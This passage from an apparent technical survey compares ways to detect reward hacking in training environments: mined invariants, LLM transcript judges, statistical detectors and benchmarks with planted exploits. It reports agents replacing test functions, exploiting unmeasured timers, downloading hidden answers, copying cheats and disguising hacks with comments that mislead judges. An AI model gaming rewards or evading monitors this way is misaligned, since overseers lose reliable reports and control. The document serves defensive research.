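The paper doesn't define the denominator of this rate. If the rate is the share of checked rules that fail on a correct program, the number of false alarms grows with the number of rules. Six programs produced about 3,000 rules, so up to 60 might fail on each new program. The researchers cut the 3,000 to 100, favouring functions that change often or have had little testing. At the same rate, up to two of those 100 might fail.

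Moving rules to a different group did little harm in most cases. The false alarm rate rose only for image networks, from 0.65% within the group to 2.62%. For language modelling, it fell from 1.54% to 0.93%. Rates can fall in a more distant program because many rules never apply there, which means those rules also catch nothing.

A small share of the rules, over 8%, applied to more than 16 of the 63 programs without a false alarm. The groups averaged 16 programs, so these rules generally worked outside their own group. Of the 8,172 rules that concern only PyTorch, 23% transferred this widely. Both figures exclude rules that had already raised a false alarm, so the share of all mined rules would be lower. Every remaining rule applied to at least one program besides those it came from, and rules with preconditions generally transferred better than rules without them.

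The examples also have to use the right features. The researchers took the errors that TrainCheck could catch and varied the source of the rules.

| Source of the rules | Number of example programs | Errors caught, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same program with other settings | 2 | 91% |
| Different programs that do similar work | 2 | 82% |
| Random tutorials for the library | 5 | 76% |

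One error involved a mixture of experts, a network made of many specialised parts. Only one of the 15 available DeepSpeed tutorials trains such a network, so a random choice of five has a one-in-three chance of including it. According to the slides, a single well-chosen example was enough to catch 77% of the errors in PyTorch programs, and three were enough to catch them all.

Mining can be slow, taking 38 hours on the largest set of traces, but rules that transfer to other programs need to be mined only once. Jiang and Huang presented TrainCheck as an open-source framework in their March 2026 talk, *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*.

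### Accidental errors and exploits

A reinforcement learning run often uses the same libraries to train its agent, so TrainCheck could monitor the training code, but it wouldn't catch an exploit there. When the Q\*bert agent found the blinking platforms, any rule that broke was inside the game, and the training code could have been working correctly, changing the weights in the direction that earned more points.

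The 20 errors were also accidents. Faulty code such as BLOOM's runs repeatedly regardless of what the network has learned, so a monitor detects a violation almost immediately. But an environment bug may have no effect for millions of steps until an agent reaches it. An invariant that catches it must be mined from an example that runs the same part of the shared code, as with the mixture-of-experts tutorial, and ordinary examples seldom run the code where exploits occur.

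Another drawback of sharing code is that programs also share its bugs. TrainCheck could infer that copied layers stay equal because the example program used a different optimizer from BLOOM's. If the example had used BLOOM's faulty optimizer and clipped its gradients, its copies would have diverged too, and the miner might never have found the rule. Similarly, if every recorded simulation uses a physics engine that sometimes creates energy in collisions, the recordings may include a few such collisions, and a miner that allows no exceptions will discard the rule that energy can't be created.

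### Rules mined from thousands of projects

Researchers have also looked for shared rules in much larger collections of ordinary software. *Learning from 6,000 Projects* (Gruska, Wasylkowski and Zeller, 2010) mined 6,097 C projects from a Linux distribution, totaling 200 million lines. It analyzed the source code without running it and extracted 15.8 million different pairs of calls that use the same value in a fixed order within a function, such as opening a directory and later closing it. To check a project, the tool looks for sets of pairs that occur together in at least 200 functions, then reports any function that contains only some of the pairs in a set.

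In one case, a chat program called `bind` to attach a socket to an address before it called `setsockopt` to allow the address to be reused, so the second call had no effect. The correct order appeared in hundreds of other projects but nowhere in that program, so no miner could have learned it from the program's own code.

The tool reported 136 anomalies in 20 randomly chosen projects. Gruska and colleagues inspected roughly the top-ranked quarter from each project, 50 in all.

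| Verdict | Anomalies |
| --- | --- |
| Defect | 4 |
| Code that works but is poorly written | 7 |
| False alarm | 39 |

Even after ranking, 78% of the inspected alarms were false. Gruska and colleagues point out that mature software has few bugs left. A new training environment would probably have more.

Mining across projects seems better than mining each one alone. In *Investigating Next Steps in Static API-Misuse Detection*, Amann, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) built a detector for misused library functions in Java programs and tested it both ways.

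| Where the rules come from | Known mistakes found | Alarms that were real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The program being checked | 20.9% | 21.9% |
| Other projects | 42.2% | 33.0% |

With perfect examples to learn from, the detector found 72.5% of known mistakes, so a shortage of good examples explains much of the gap. Even with rules from other projects, two thirds of the alarms were false. In an earlier test of four detectors, about a third of false alarms, on average, came from uses that were unusual but correct. Tunnelling in Breakout would cause the same problem.

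In *Mining Preconditions of APIs in Large-scale Code Corpus*, Nguyen, Dyer and colleagues (2014) got much cleaner rules by looking only for conditions that programs check before they call a function in Java's standard library. If many unrelated programs check that a position is not negative before they ask for the character at that position, the condition is probably a requirement of the library, whereas a condition that appears in only one program is probably specific to that program. In almost 120 million lines of code, this method found 75% to 80% of the known preconditions, and 82% to 84% of the conditions it reported were right. It also found five that the human-written specifications had missed.

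The same idea could help sort rules mined from environments. A rule that holds in fifty simulations built on one physics engine probably describes the engine, while a top speed that appears in only one of them is more likely an accident of the recordings. But filtering out every rare rule would also remove the rule that a Q\*bert level ends when the last platform changes colour, which is true and useful but found in no other game. For an exploit detector, a rule that appears in only one environment needs more evidence from that environment before it is discarded.

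People can also write the shared rules themselves. *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs?* notes that rules about a standard library can find bugs in many kinds of project without any knowledge of what each project does. Shen and colleagues could therefore check more than a thousand projects against the same Python rules. Developers have confirmed or fixed 44 of the 93 problems the researchers reported, and rejected 12.

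One of those rules seems useful for coding environments. It forbids checking whether a program may use a file and then opening that file in a separate operation, because someone could swap the file in between. A reward program that inspects an agent's submission and later reads it again has the same weakness if the agent has left a process running. The rule would flag the reward program's code before any agent had exploited it, without requiring clean traces.

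### Rules proposed by a language model

A language model can propose invariants for a new program even if that program shares no library with earlier ones. It was trained on a great deal of code and text, and can guess from names and comments what the program is supposed to do. Arvan and colleagues' tool Oca works this way, and a much smaller share of its invariants were wrong than of Daikon's. The procedure carried over to all six Java projects in their comparison without new templates, though the model proposed new invariants for each.

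Having a language model propose invariants is probably the most practical way to cover a key game, a coin game and a delivery game with one tool. For each game, the model could propose that objects don't appear from nowhere, using that game's own variables. But the success rate may not transfer as well as the method. Even on smart contracts, many of the conditions from FLAMES broke normal functions. Contracts and Java libraries are also common on the internet, whereas a company's private environment may have rules that weren't in the model's training data. Famous games might be easier, since the training data is likely to mention, for example, that clearing Breakout's wall brings up a second one.

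A trained model can also sort invariants that another tool has mined. Hellendoorn et al. (2019) checked Daikon's invariants by hand on a varied set of projects and found that most were wrong. They proposed training a model to recognise the good ones from the source code. This requires far more labelled examples than people could produce, so their solution was to run Daikon on part of a project's tests, then use the full set to label each invariant by whether it still held. They acknowledged that these labels are unreliable and planned to test the model on invariants that people had judged.

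Environment developers could copy this approach with little effort. They could mine rules from 100 episodes in each of many environments, label each rule by whether it still holds over another 100,000 episodes, and train a model to predict which rules mined in a new environment would hold too. This should remove many rules that held only by coincidence, but it would not remove a rule such as "the ball never goes above the top row of bricks" if no player in the 100,000 episodes tunneled through the bricks.

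### Which environments share enough code

A finished invariant can transfer between two environments only if they share the code that handles what the invariant describes. The table applies this condition to four common cases. Its entries are judgements, since the measurements above come from other kinds of software.

| Shared code | Rules that could transfer | Rules each environment still needs |
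| --- | --- | --- |
| A physics engine such as MuJoCo | Energy rises by no more than the work that motors and outside forces do, apart from small numerical errors | Which moves are legal and what earns reward |
| An Atari emulator | Almost none about play | Everything about score, lives and levels |
| A test runner and sandbox | Test files stay the same; a success code comes with a full test summary | Where answers might be hidden, and which downloads are allowed |
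| The Gymnasium interface | No reward arrives between the end of an episode and the next reset | Everything about the task |

The physics rule could catch an agent that gets launched into the air by a faulty collision. It would miss box surfing, because the agent's own movement force supplied the energy. Catching that requires a rule such as "an agent that isn't touching the ground can't push itself along". This rule could carry over to other walking simulations but would be false for a drone. A miner could learn a precondition that limits the rule to walkers if its examples included both walkers and drones.

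The recorder and the templates carry over from one Atari game to another, but the finished rules don't, because each game's programmers decided what to store in each byte of memory. For example, byte 57 might hold the level in one game and an enemy's position in another.

Invariants seem most likely to carry over between coding environments, partly because agents exploit these environments in similar ways. *Maco-RL* reports agents copying existing solutions in two training environments and two benchmarks, though not always from the version history. In one *MiMo-V2.6* case, the agent instead looked up which later versions of the software had been published. A ready-made rule about the version history would transfer to all these environments but miss most of the ways agents find existing solutions.

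Such a rule also needs a precondition. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which trained agents to work from a command line, describes removing the version history from Terminal-Bench tasks that don't need it. For the other tasks, the developers keep the history and check each command before it runs. They based their blocking rules on exploits they had seen, and they vary the checks by environment. A miner trained only on repair tasks might learn "the agent never reads old versions" and flag every honest attempt to recover a deleted file.

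*BenchShield* is the closest test of whether one set of rules can serve many agent tasks, although people wrote its rules and it monitors evaluations rather than training. It checks the same six requirements everywhere:

- the agent can't see hidden answers or tests
- it can't change anything that belongs to the grader
- only the files that the task asks for reach the grader
- the reported score comes from the grader
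- a crash or timeout never counts as a pass
- protected or leftover information doesn't leak through logs or into later runs

In 144 runs on tasks from three benchmarks, the system flagged 50 of the 60 runs that contained a deliberate exploit and wrongly flagged 3 of the 84 honest ones. It gave no verdict on 18 runs. Language models interpreted part of the evidence, so these results don't come from the rules alone. Of the honest runs, 34 only carried out the official solution. All the tasks had to run on the same software, BenchFlow, and a task in another format must be converted first.

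One of its cases involves an exploit that shared rules can't catch. Agents had to work out which records in a telecoms dataset referred to the same customer, and they were allowed to use the internet. One agent found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and submitted them in the required format. The submission looked like any other. To catch this, a monitor needs the information that this particular download contains the answers, which a general rule about downloads can't supply. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* has a similar limitation. Its idea of planting a detectable bug is general, but someone has to adapt the bug to each environment.

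Mined rules transfer most easily between versions of one environment, much as TrainCheck did best with rules from the same program under other settings. Developers who add levels to the coin game can keep most of their rules, as long as the rule about the coin total doesn't contain a fixed number.

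## What to do when an invariant is violated during training

Suppose the coin game's monitor flags an episode during a training run. The developers can respond in at least five ways, and they have to choose before they know whether the alarm is real.

| Response | Cost if the episode was honest | Effect on a real exploit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log the episode for review | A few minutes of a reviewer's time | The agent keeps learning it until someone reads the log |
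| Drop the episode from training | The agent learns nothing from the episode | Episodes that the monitor misses still reinforce it |
| Withhold or reduce the reward | The agent learns to avoid what it did | It stops paying if the penalty is large enough |
| Block the action | The agent can't take a legitimate action | It fails whenever the monitor recognises it in time |
| Repair the environment | Developers' time, and perhaps a broken feature | It stops working for every agent |

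Logging violations can't make the agent worse, but with up to 20,000 false alarms in a million episodes, as in the earlier example, nobody will read most of the log. Dropping flagged episodes may remove many of those the agent could have learned most from, even if it removes only 2% of exploit-free episodes, because new skills tend to raise alarms.

### How a penalty can make the better strategy lose

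Suppose the coin game also deducts 0.05 points for every step. An agent that collects all five coins in 40 steps scores 5 − 2 = 3 points, and one that takes the 24-step shortcut scores 5 − 1.2 = 3.8. The mined rule that no episode ends in under 31 steps flags the shortcut every time. If each alarm deducts one point, the shortcut scores only 2.8, and training will favour the slower route.

The size of the penalty may hardly matter. GRPO, an algorithm widely used to train language models, compares several attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Attempts with a positive result become more likely and those with a negative result less likely. In a group of three 40-step episodes and one shortcut, the results are:

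| Response to the alarm | Shortcut's reward | Group average | Shortcut's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log it | 3.8 | 3.2 | +1.73 |
| Drop the episode | None | 3.0 | None |
| Deduct one point | 2.8 | 2.95 | −1.73 |

With the penalty, training pushes the agent away from the shortcut exactly as hard as it would have pushed the agent towards it without the penalty. Deducting 0.81 points would have the same effect, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences.

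More generally, suppose a better strategy earns *G* more points than a worse one but raises alarms in an extra fraction *f* of episodes. With a penalty of *P* points per alarm, the better strategy scores lower when *P* × *f* > *G*. Here *f* is 1 and *G* is 0.8, so the penalty must stay below 0.8 points. But if the wall trick earns 20 extra points and the monitor flags it 90% of the time, the penalty must exceed 20 / 0.9, or about 22 points, to outweigh the gain. No single penalty meets both conditions, so developers can instead penalise only violations of the coin total, which the shortcut never breaks, and log violations of the step limit.

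Penalties have another drawback. Experiments reviewed by Vaid found that training against a detector can teach an agent to evade detection rather than stop the behaviour.

### Dropping and penalising in a real training run

*Steering RL Training* compares dropping with penalising on Qwen3-4B, a small language model learning to solve programming problems. The environment has the bug described earlier, which lets an answer replace the environment's test function with its own. With no monitor, the model found the bug within about 100 training steps in every run. After training, it exploited the bug in 79% of its answers to test problems.

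The researchers first used a perfect detector that ran the real tests on every answer. The penalty equalled the reward for a correct answer, so a flagged exploit gained nothing. Penalising flagged answers reduced exploits to about 0%, and dropping those answers reduced exploits to 0.9%. Both methods also produced agents that were better at programming than agents trained in an environment without the bug, which surprised the researchers.

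The 0.9% seems to come from a related behaviour, in which answers were correct but also replaced the test function. The detector didn't count these as exploits, so they kept earning reward and became more common. A mined rule requiring the test function to stay unchanged would have flagged them too.

The researchers then flipped some of the detector's labels to make it right only 90% or 70% of the time. Penalising still prevented more exploits than dropping did, but it harmed the model's programming ability more. The penalty applies to the whole answer, so when the detector wrongly flags an honest one, the model may learn to avoid good code.

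Even so, one of the three runs that combined penalties with the 90% detector ended in widespread exploitation. This may be because exploiting the bug still earns more reward on average than giving an honest wrong answer when the model can't solve a problem. If the detector misses one exploit in ten, an exploit earns a tenth of the full reward on average, while an honest wrong answer earns nothing, or less if the detector flags it. With only three runs per setting, though, the differences between imperfect detectors are uncertain.

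### Blocking the action

*A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Mallozzi, Castellano et al.) describes WiseML, which blocks actions that would violate an invariant. People write the invariants by hand, and each applies in a particular context, such as when the agent is next to water. If the agent proposes a forbidden action, WiseML either substitutes a safe action chosen by the developer or asks the agent for another. It also gives the agent a negative reward for the attempt.

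The researchers tested WiseML on random grids with two rooms. The agent had to reach a goal in the far corner without stepping into water, which covered a quarter of the free tiles and killed it. It also had to turn on a light before entering the second room, because it couldn't see hazards in the dark. The agent gained 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for dying, 0.1 for each violation and 0.005 for each step. One false alarm would therefore lower its score as much as 20 extra steps.

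For each grid size, they trained agents on 30 grids, ten times with WiseML and ten times without.

| Grid size | Runs that learned the task, with WiseML | Runs that learned the task, without | Average deaths in successful runs without WiseML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 × 7 | 96% | 78% | 4,484 |
| 9 × 9 | 91% | 48% | 8,302 |
| 11 × 11 | 81% | 33% | 5,970 |
| 13 × 13 | 55% | 9% | 2,664 |
| 15 × 15 | 66% | 2% | 3,053 |

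No agent died with WiseML. Where agents learned the task both with and without WiseML, those with it learned 39% to 55% faster on average, depending on grid size. However, two of the five rules made the agent switch on the light and open the door whenever it came across them. Both actions help the agent reach the goal, so some of the improvement probably came from giving it part of the solution, although Mallozzi and colleagues describe the rules as unrelated to the task.

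The experiment also assumes that the monitor detects everything correctly, so it doesn't measure the harm false alarms do. If a monitor misclassified the only dry path as water, the agent could never reach the goal, however long it trained.

Many mined invariants would be harder to enforce. WiseML can detect that a step leads into water before the agent takes it, but a monitor can check the coin total only after a pick-up. To block the wall trick, the environment would have to save its state before each step and restore it after a violation, much as Ethereum cancels a transaction that fails a check. Mallozzi and colleagues leave more systematic ways of finding invariants, which could include mining, to future work.

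### ClearView, which repaired a browser under attack

*Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009) describes ClearView, a system that uses mined invariants against attackers by repairing programs while they run. It works on compiled Windows programs and doesn't need their source code.

ClearView detects attacks with two separate monitors, not with its invariants. Memory Firewall stops the program when it is about to jump to code it shouldn't run, and Heap Guard stops it when it writes outside a block of memory. Their designers built both to never flag a normal run.

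Before any attack, Daikon records normal use and infers simple rules about values in the program's memory. In the test, ClearView used three templates: a value is one of a known set, a value is at least some minimum, or one value is no greater than another. When a monitor detects an attack, ClearView goes through four steps:

1. Select the rules that apply near the point of failure and start checking them.
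2. Wait for the attack to happen twice more, and look for rules that fail just before the monitor stops the program but always hold in normal runs.
3. Build patches that make a broken rule true again, for instance by changing a value or skipping a function call.
4. Try the patches one at a time, and discard any that let the failure return or make the program crash.

One attack made the Firefox browser calculate a negative length for a piece of text. The function that copied the text treated this as a very large positive number and overwrote other memory, which let the attacker run code. ClearView had inferred that the length was always at least one. Its patch set the length to one whenever it was lower, and Firefox kept running.

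The US defence research agency DARPA hired an outside company, Sparta, to attack a group of computers running Firefox under ClearView's protection. Sparta's eleven engineers had ClearView's source code, its learned invariants and its developers' analysis of its weaknesses. They prepared exploits for ten defects in Firefox, and the monitors stopped all of the exploits.

| Did ClearView repair the fault? | Exploits |
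| --- | --- |
| Yes, during the exercise | 7 |
| Yes, after the developers changed a setting or recorded more pages | 2 |
| No | 1 |

For one of the two later repairs, ClearView had to search for rules in more of the functions that were running when the program failed. For the other, Daikon needed recordings of more varied web pages. Repairing the fault that ClearView never fixed would have required a rule comparing the sum of several lengths with another length, which none of Daikon's templates could express.

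A successful patch took an average of 4.9 minutes from the first attack. Perkins and colleagues compare this with an average of 28 days for developers to write and distribute a fix. The attackers also chose 57 ordinary web pages to check the patches for side effects. None of the pages triggered a repair, and the patched browser displayed them all correctly.

The conditions favoured ClearView in one way, because its developers had recorded twelve web pages that used parts of Firefox with known vulnerabilities, and mined rules only from those parts. Recording also increased the time to load the twelve pages from 5.2 seconds to 1,600.

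Surviving an attack is a lower standard than fixing the program properly. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) concluded that at least four of the nine successful patches were correct. Martin Rinard, a co-author, also worked on ClearView. A browser can show a slightly wrong page and still be useful, but in a training environment, a patch that forced the coin total back to 5 by deleting the wrong coin would change the task the agent was learning.

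### Pairing a violation with a jump in reward

ClearView checks its invariants only after a monitor, such as Memory Firewall, has found independent evidence of an attack, so an invariant that is merely too narrow rarely does harm. Most training environments have no equivalent monitor. A sudden jump in reward is weaker evidence of an exploit, but it is available wherever the reward can vary widely.

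In the earlier example, a monitor raised up to 20,000 false alarms and 90 real ones. Suppose the reward jumps in 80% of the flagged exploits and in 1% of the honest episodes that break a rule. Raising an alarm only when an episode both breaks a rule and shows a reward jump would leave 72 real alarms and 200 false ones, so the share of real alarms would rise from 0.45% to 26%. The 1% is probably too low, since an agent that learns a new skill, such as tunnelling in Breakout, can also break a rule and show a reward jump.

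*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reward jumps in this way when training a language model to speed up programs for graphics processors. The reward was the speed-up over a reference program. In early training, 82 of 250 programs exploited the timer by moving work to a parallel queue that it didn't measure, which produced an apparent 18-fold speed-up overall. The researchers changed the timer to wait for every queue.

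They also added a second model that checks a program for exploits whenever the reward jumps. It receives the three most similar cases from a database of known exploits. If a program appears more than three times as fast as the reference, or more than twice as fast as the previous record, they time it again on another processor and accept the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%.

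Automatically penalising large jumps would have been a mistake. The final programs were 3.12 times as fast as the originals on average, and the best was 120 times as fast. One program ran 64 times as fast because the model had replaced a full matrix multiplication with a much simpler calculation. The invariant "all work finishes before the timer stops" could help separate this from the timer trick, since it would hold for the faster calculation and fail for the trick.

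This pairing doesn't work when the reward is only pass or fail, so developers would need another sign, such as a sudden rise in the pass rate on problems the agent had always failed.

### Why confirmed exploits call for a repair

Consistently rejecting an exploit may not stop it from spreading. In Vaid's experiments, each programming problem had one test with a wrong expected answer, so no correct program could pass, and the instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions before other agents saw them and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record, 59 (34%) cheated too. In another, copying fell only from 96% to 68% with an added line saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater.

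These agents were language models with fixed weights, so they copied what they read rather than learning from reward. But some training methods also show agents earlier attempts. In *CUDA-L1*, each prompt includes two earlier programs and their scores. If an exploit were among the stored programs, dropping its episode from the training update would still leave it there to copy. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that exploits learned in reinforcement learning can spread to stronger models through code, shared memory and written plans. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

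Correcting the faulty test would remove the reason to cheat, since honest programs would then pass. Vaid didn't test this, but added a note saying the test was faulty. With the note, copying fell from 86% to 44% in one model and only from 95% to 81% in another, so disclosing a bug is not an adequate replacement for fixing it.

An environment can need repair even when the agent may have passed by accident. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that put its tests in the wrong file and still passed because the grading code was too weak.

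Repairs can also do damage. If developers mistook tunnelling in Breakout for a bug and stopped the ball from going above the wall, they would remove the best strategy in the game. Automatic repairs need particular care. Qi and colleagues examined 110 patches from GenProg, a system that accepts any patch that passes a program's tests, and found that 104 were equivalent to deleting part of the program. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) uses successful exploits to guide repairs to the reward code, then checks that agents can still complete the task legitimately.

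To help check the fix, developers can replay the recorded clean episodes they mined for invariants in the repaired environment and confirm that each one earns the same reward as before. They can then replay the exploit and confirm that it no longer earns extra reward. If the agent has already learned the exploit, they can resume training from a checkpoint saved before then.

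## Other detectors, and how mined invariants could be tested against them

Developers can only fix an exploit they know about. Several kinds of reward hacking detector already exist, so a tool that mines invariants is worth building only if it catches exploits the others miss, or catches the same ones with fewer false alarms or fewer resources.

### Language models that read transcripts

A language model can judge a run by reading its transcript and scoring how suspicious it looks. The judge needs a text transcript and a description of the task. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested this approach on programming problems where agents could cheat by hard-coding the test cases or editing the test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection very little.

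*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges on 5,021 responses from six public datasets. Its main measure is AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen hack a higher score than a randomly chosen clean response. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, reached 0.962. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite raised the fewest false alarms, flagging 2.2% of clean responses. Rare exploits are a problem for judges too. In the earlier example of a million training episodes, a 2.2% rate would produce about 22,000 false alarms, slightly more than the 100 mined ranges would.

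The four strongest judges with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of long transcripts with many tool calls, which most resemble what a coding agent produces in training. They also did worst on hacks that interfere with the environment, such as changing a timeout or patching the program that runs the tests. They classified 54% to 72% of these correctly, compared with at least 98% of attempts to rewrite the reward code. However, the dataset has at most 43 examples of environment interference.

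*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) compared judges against hand-written rules. An agent had to match orders with delivery records, and its visible score was the fraction of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by taking unfinished orders off the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, played 60 episodes, including 14 attempts to cheat and 35 honest failures.

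| Detector | Attempts caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told which two actions count as cheating | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to judge by the effect on the score | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to judge by the effect on the score | 9 | 1 |
| Two hand-written rules | 14 | 1 |

The rules' perfect catch rate is less impressive than it looks, because they check the same two conditions that Kezendirane used to label the attempts. Kezendirane also tested a third way to cheat, which neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned. An agent that has completed two of its four orders can raise its score from 50% to 67% by adding two easy orders from another batch and completing them. Gemini flagged none of 30 scripted episodes of this, although it usually described the extra orders correctly. Llama flagged all 25 in the second set and none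 of 25 honest episodes that looked similar, but its explanations described actions that hadn't happened. When Kezendirane also gave it a list of state changes, it flagged 15 of the honest episodes too.

Judges become less reliable when they influence training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found that explanatory text around the code, or comments that make a hack look innocent, can mislead a judge. When a judge monitored training, training favoured the hacks that judges tend to miss. The share of reward hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% without a judge to 29% with one, and the share with print statements that label the test cases rose from 5% to 21%.

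Another approach is to have an optimiser rewrite the agent's prompt instead of its weights, so that any exploit the optimiser finds tends to appear in the prompt in plain words. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) tested a monitor that read such prompts in three settings. In two settings, the monitor flagged 4% and 5% of the prompts that rarely caused hacking. In the third, it flagged 54% of them (30 of 56), mostly because they told the model to cheat but the model didn't reliably do so. About 95% of all the prompts flagged in the third setting still caused hacking at least a fifth of the time, because nearly all the prompts in that setting did.

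### Comparing an agent with normal behaviour

For agents that don't produce text, researchers have mostly used statistics. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt proposed comparing a new agent's choices with those of a trusted agent. One suitable measure is the Hellinger distance. If the trusted agent takes action *i* with probability *pᵢ* and the new agent takes it with probability *qᵢ*, the distance is

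√(1 − Σ √(*pᵢqᵢ*))

The distance is 0 if the two agents behave identically and 1 if they never choose the same action. If the trusted agent goes left 90% of the time in some position and the new agent goes left 20% of the time, the distance is 0.54. The detector averages the distance over many positions and raises an alarm if the average is too high.

This method works without a list of known exploits, but it requires a trusted agent that plays reasonably well. It also can't distinguish an exploit from a new skill, such as tunnelling in Breakout.

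Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, combined six detectors, including the one described earlier that flags unusual scores, and tested them against experts' labels. A January 2026 revision has a new title, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, and a different abstract. The figures below, including those for environment exploits, are from the first version.

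| Type of hacking | Sign of it | Share caught | Share of alarms that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specification gaming | Reward is out of proportion to true performance | 87.1% | 82.3% |
| Reward tampering | Rewards have odd statistics, such as sudden jumps | 74.8% | 72.1% |
| Proxy optimisation | Reward and true performance stop rising together | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Objective misalignment | Unusual sequences of three actions | 81.2% | 77.6% |
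| Environment exploits | Scores far outside the usual range | 79.8% | 75.1% |
| Wireheading | Changed reward signals, or unauthorised access to the reward code | 84.7% | 81.2% |
| All six combined | | 81.7% | 78.4% |

The first and third detectors need a measure of true performance, which a panel of five experts helped to define for each environment. Developers who could always compute this measure could use it as the reward and would have much less need for a detector. The detector for environment exploits is essentially a range invariant, with a wide margin, on a single number.

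The combined results and the rate of hacking in the labelled episodes imply that the detectors flagged about 6% of honest episodes, which is too many for finding rare exploits. The paper also gives two AUROC values for the combined detector, 0.808 and 0.863, so small differences between its figures don't mean much.

Shihab and colleagues also tried more general methods that learn what normal episodes look like. The best was a neural network that learns to reproduce normal sequences and flags any sequence it reproduces badly. It caught 67.1% of the hacking, and 72.4% of its alarms were correct.

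### Reading many runs together

Some reward hacking is easier to see across a whole training run than in a single episode. In rubric-based training, for example, a language model scores each answer against written criteria, and the score is the reward. If the model gives higher scores to answers that contain self-praise, the agent will learn to praise its own answers.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately built in such biases by adding a bonus to the ordinary mark whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as self-praise or a particular word. They recorded the mark and the bonus separately, which let them estimate when hacking began in six of their eight training runs. In the other two, the agent never learned to exploit the bias.

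They then gave the training logs, without the separate bonuses, to an agent that compares early answers with late ones, guesses what has changed, and searches for the step where the change began. It found hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. The largest error, 82 steps, was in a run where the reference estimate spanned 142 steps. Two simpler monitors that read each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Every run contained hacking, so the test couldn't measure a false alarm rate.

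*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) describes Meerkat, which groups similar transcripts and then has an agent search the groups for violations. Among 464 successful runs on CyBench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, it found 16 (3.4%) in which the agent had cheated, about four times as many as earlier audits found.

It also examined the top-ranked entry on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The software around the model had been giving it a file of notes, which contained the exact answers for two tasks. When Stein and colleagues replaced the results of every run that mentioned the file with those of the next-best entry using the same model, the top entry's pass rate fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, and it dropped to 14th place.

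On labelled examples of reward hacking, though, Meerkat was only slightly better than judges that read one transcript at a time. Its largest advantage was in detecting misuse spread over several conversations that each look harmless alone.

### What mined invariants would add

A mined invariant also draws on many runs, but before monitoring starts, so most of the work is in recording and mining. Each check of the coin total then takes one addition and one comparison. A judge reading a million transcripts of 10,000 tokens each would have to process 10 billion tokens.

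An alarm from an invariant also includes the specific violation, such as "coins held + coins on the map = 6 at step 212, expected 5". A reviewer can check this against the recording, whereas a judge's explanation may be wrong even when its verdict is right, as happened with Llama.

Invariants don't need the agent's written reasoning, so they suit an agent that outputs only joystick moves. They also can't be misled by a reassuring comment in the code. Judges differ in how much they rely on the agent's reasoning. When Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning from the transcripts, Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.950, while a much smaller Qwen model's rose from 0.779 to 0.849. Training against invariants would still favour the exploits they miss, as it would with any detector.

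A mined rule might catch exploits that nobody thought to list. A rule mined from honest runs of Kezendirane's task might be that the final list of orders always equals the list the agent received. Adding easy orders or removing hard ones would break that rule. *BenchShield* reports a recurring kind of exploit that its own categories had missed, in which the grader loads the agent's submission in a way that lets code in the submission run. A rule about which processes the grader normally starts could catch some of these cases.

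A judge works better when an exploit can be recognized only from the meaning of the code or text, such as when a program special-cases the test inputs or an answer contains self-praise that a biased grader rewards. The two kinds of detector may therefore work best together. In Kezendirane's test, Gemini and the two rules combined caught all 14 attempts and still flagged only one honest failure.

### Environments with planted exploits

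To measure any detector's accuracy, researchers need to know which runs contain an exploit. Expert labels are expensive, and labeling the runs with a judge would be circular if a judge is one of the detectors being tested. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* avoids both problems by planting the exploits.

Its first version, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, adapts 21 text games. A layer of code between the agent and the game handles every action. The agent also gets a simulated file system, where the researchers leave things it shouldn't use. For each planted hack, a hidden function checks every action and returns 1 if the action triggers the hack in the current situation and 0 otherwise, so no one has to interpret the transcript.

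Some games have a hidden file with the solution. In the two-player games, the agent can find its opponent's private instructions, or a file that inserts text into what the opponent sees. Five games have a logical bug in their rules, and the agent can read the faulty source code. These bugs are the closest to the exploits that mined invariants are meant to catch.

| Game | Planted bug | Rule that honest games might yield |
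| --- | --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi | A larger disk can go on top of a smaller one | The disks on each peg are in order of size |
| 15-puzzle | Any two neighbouring tiles can swap places | Every move puts a tile into the gap |
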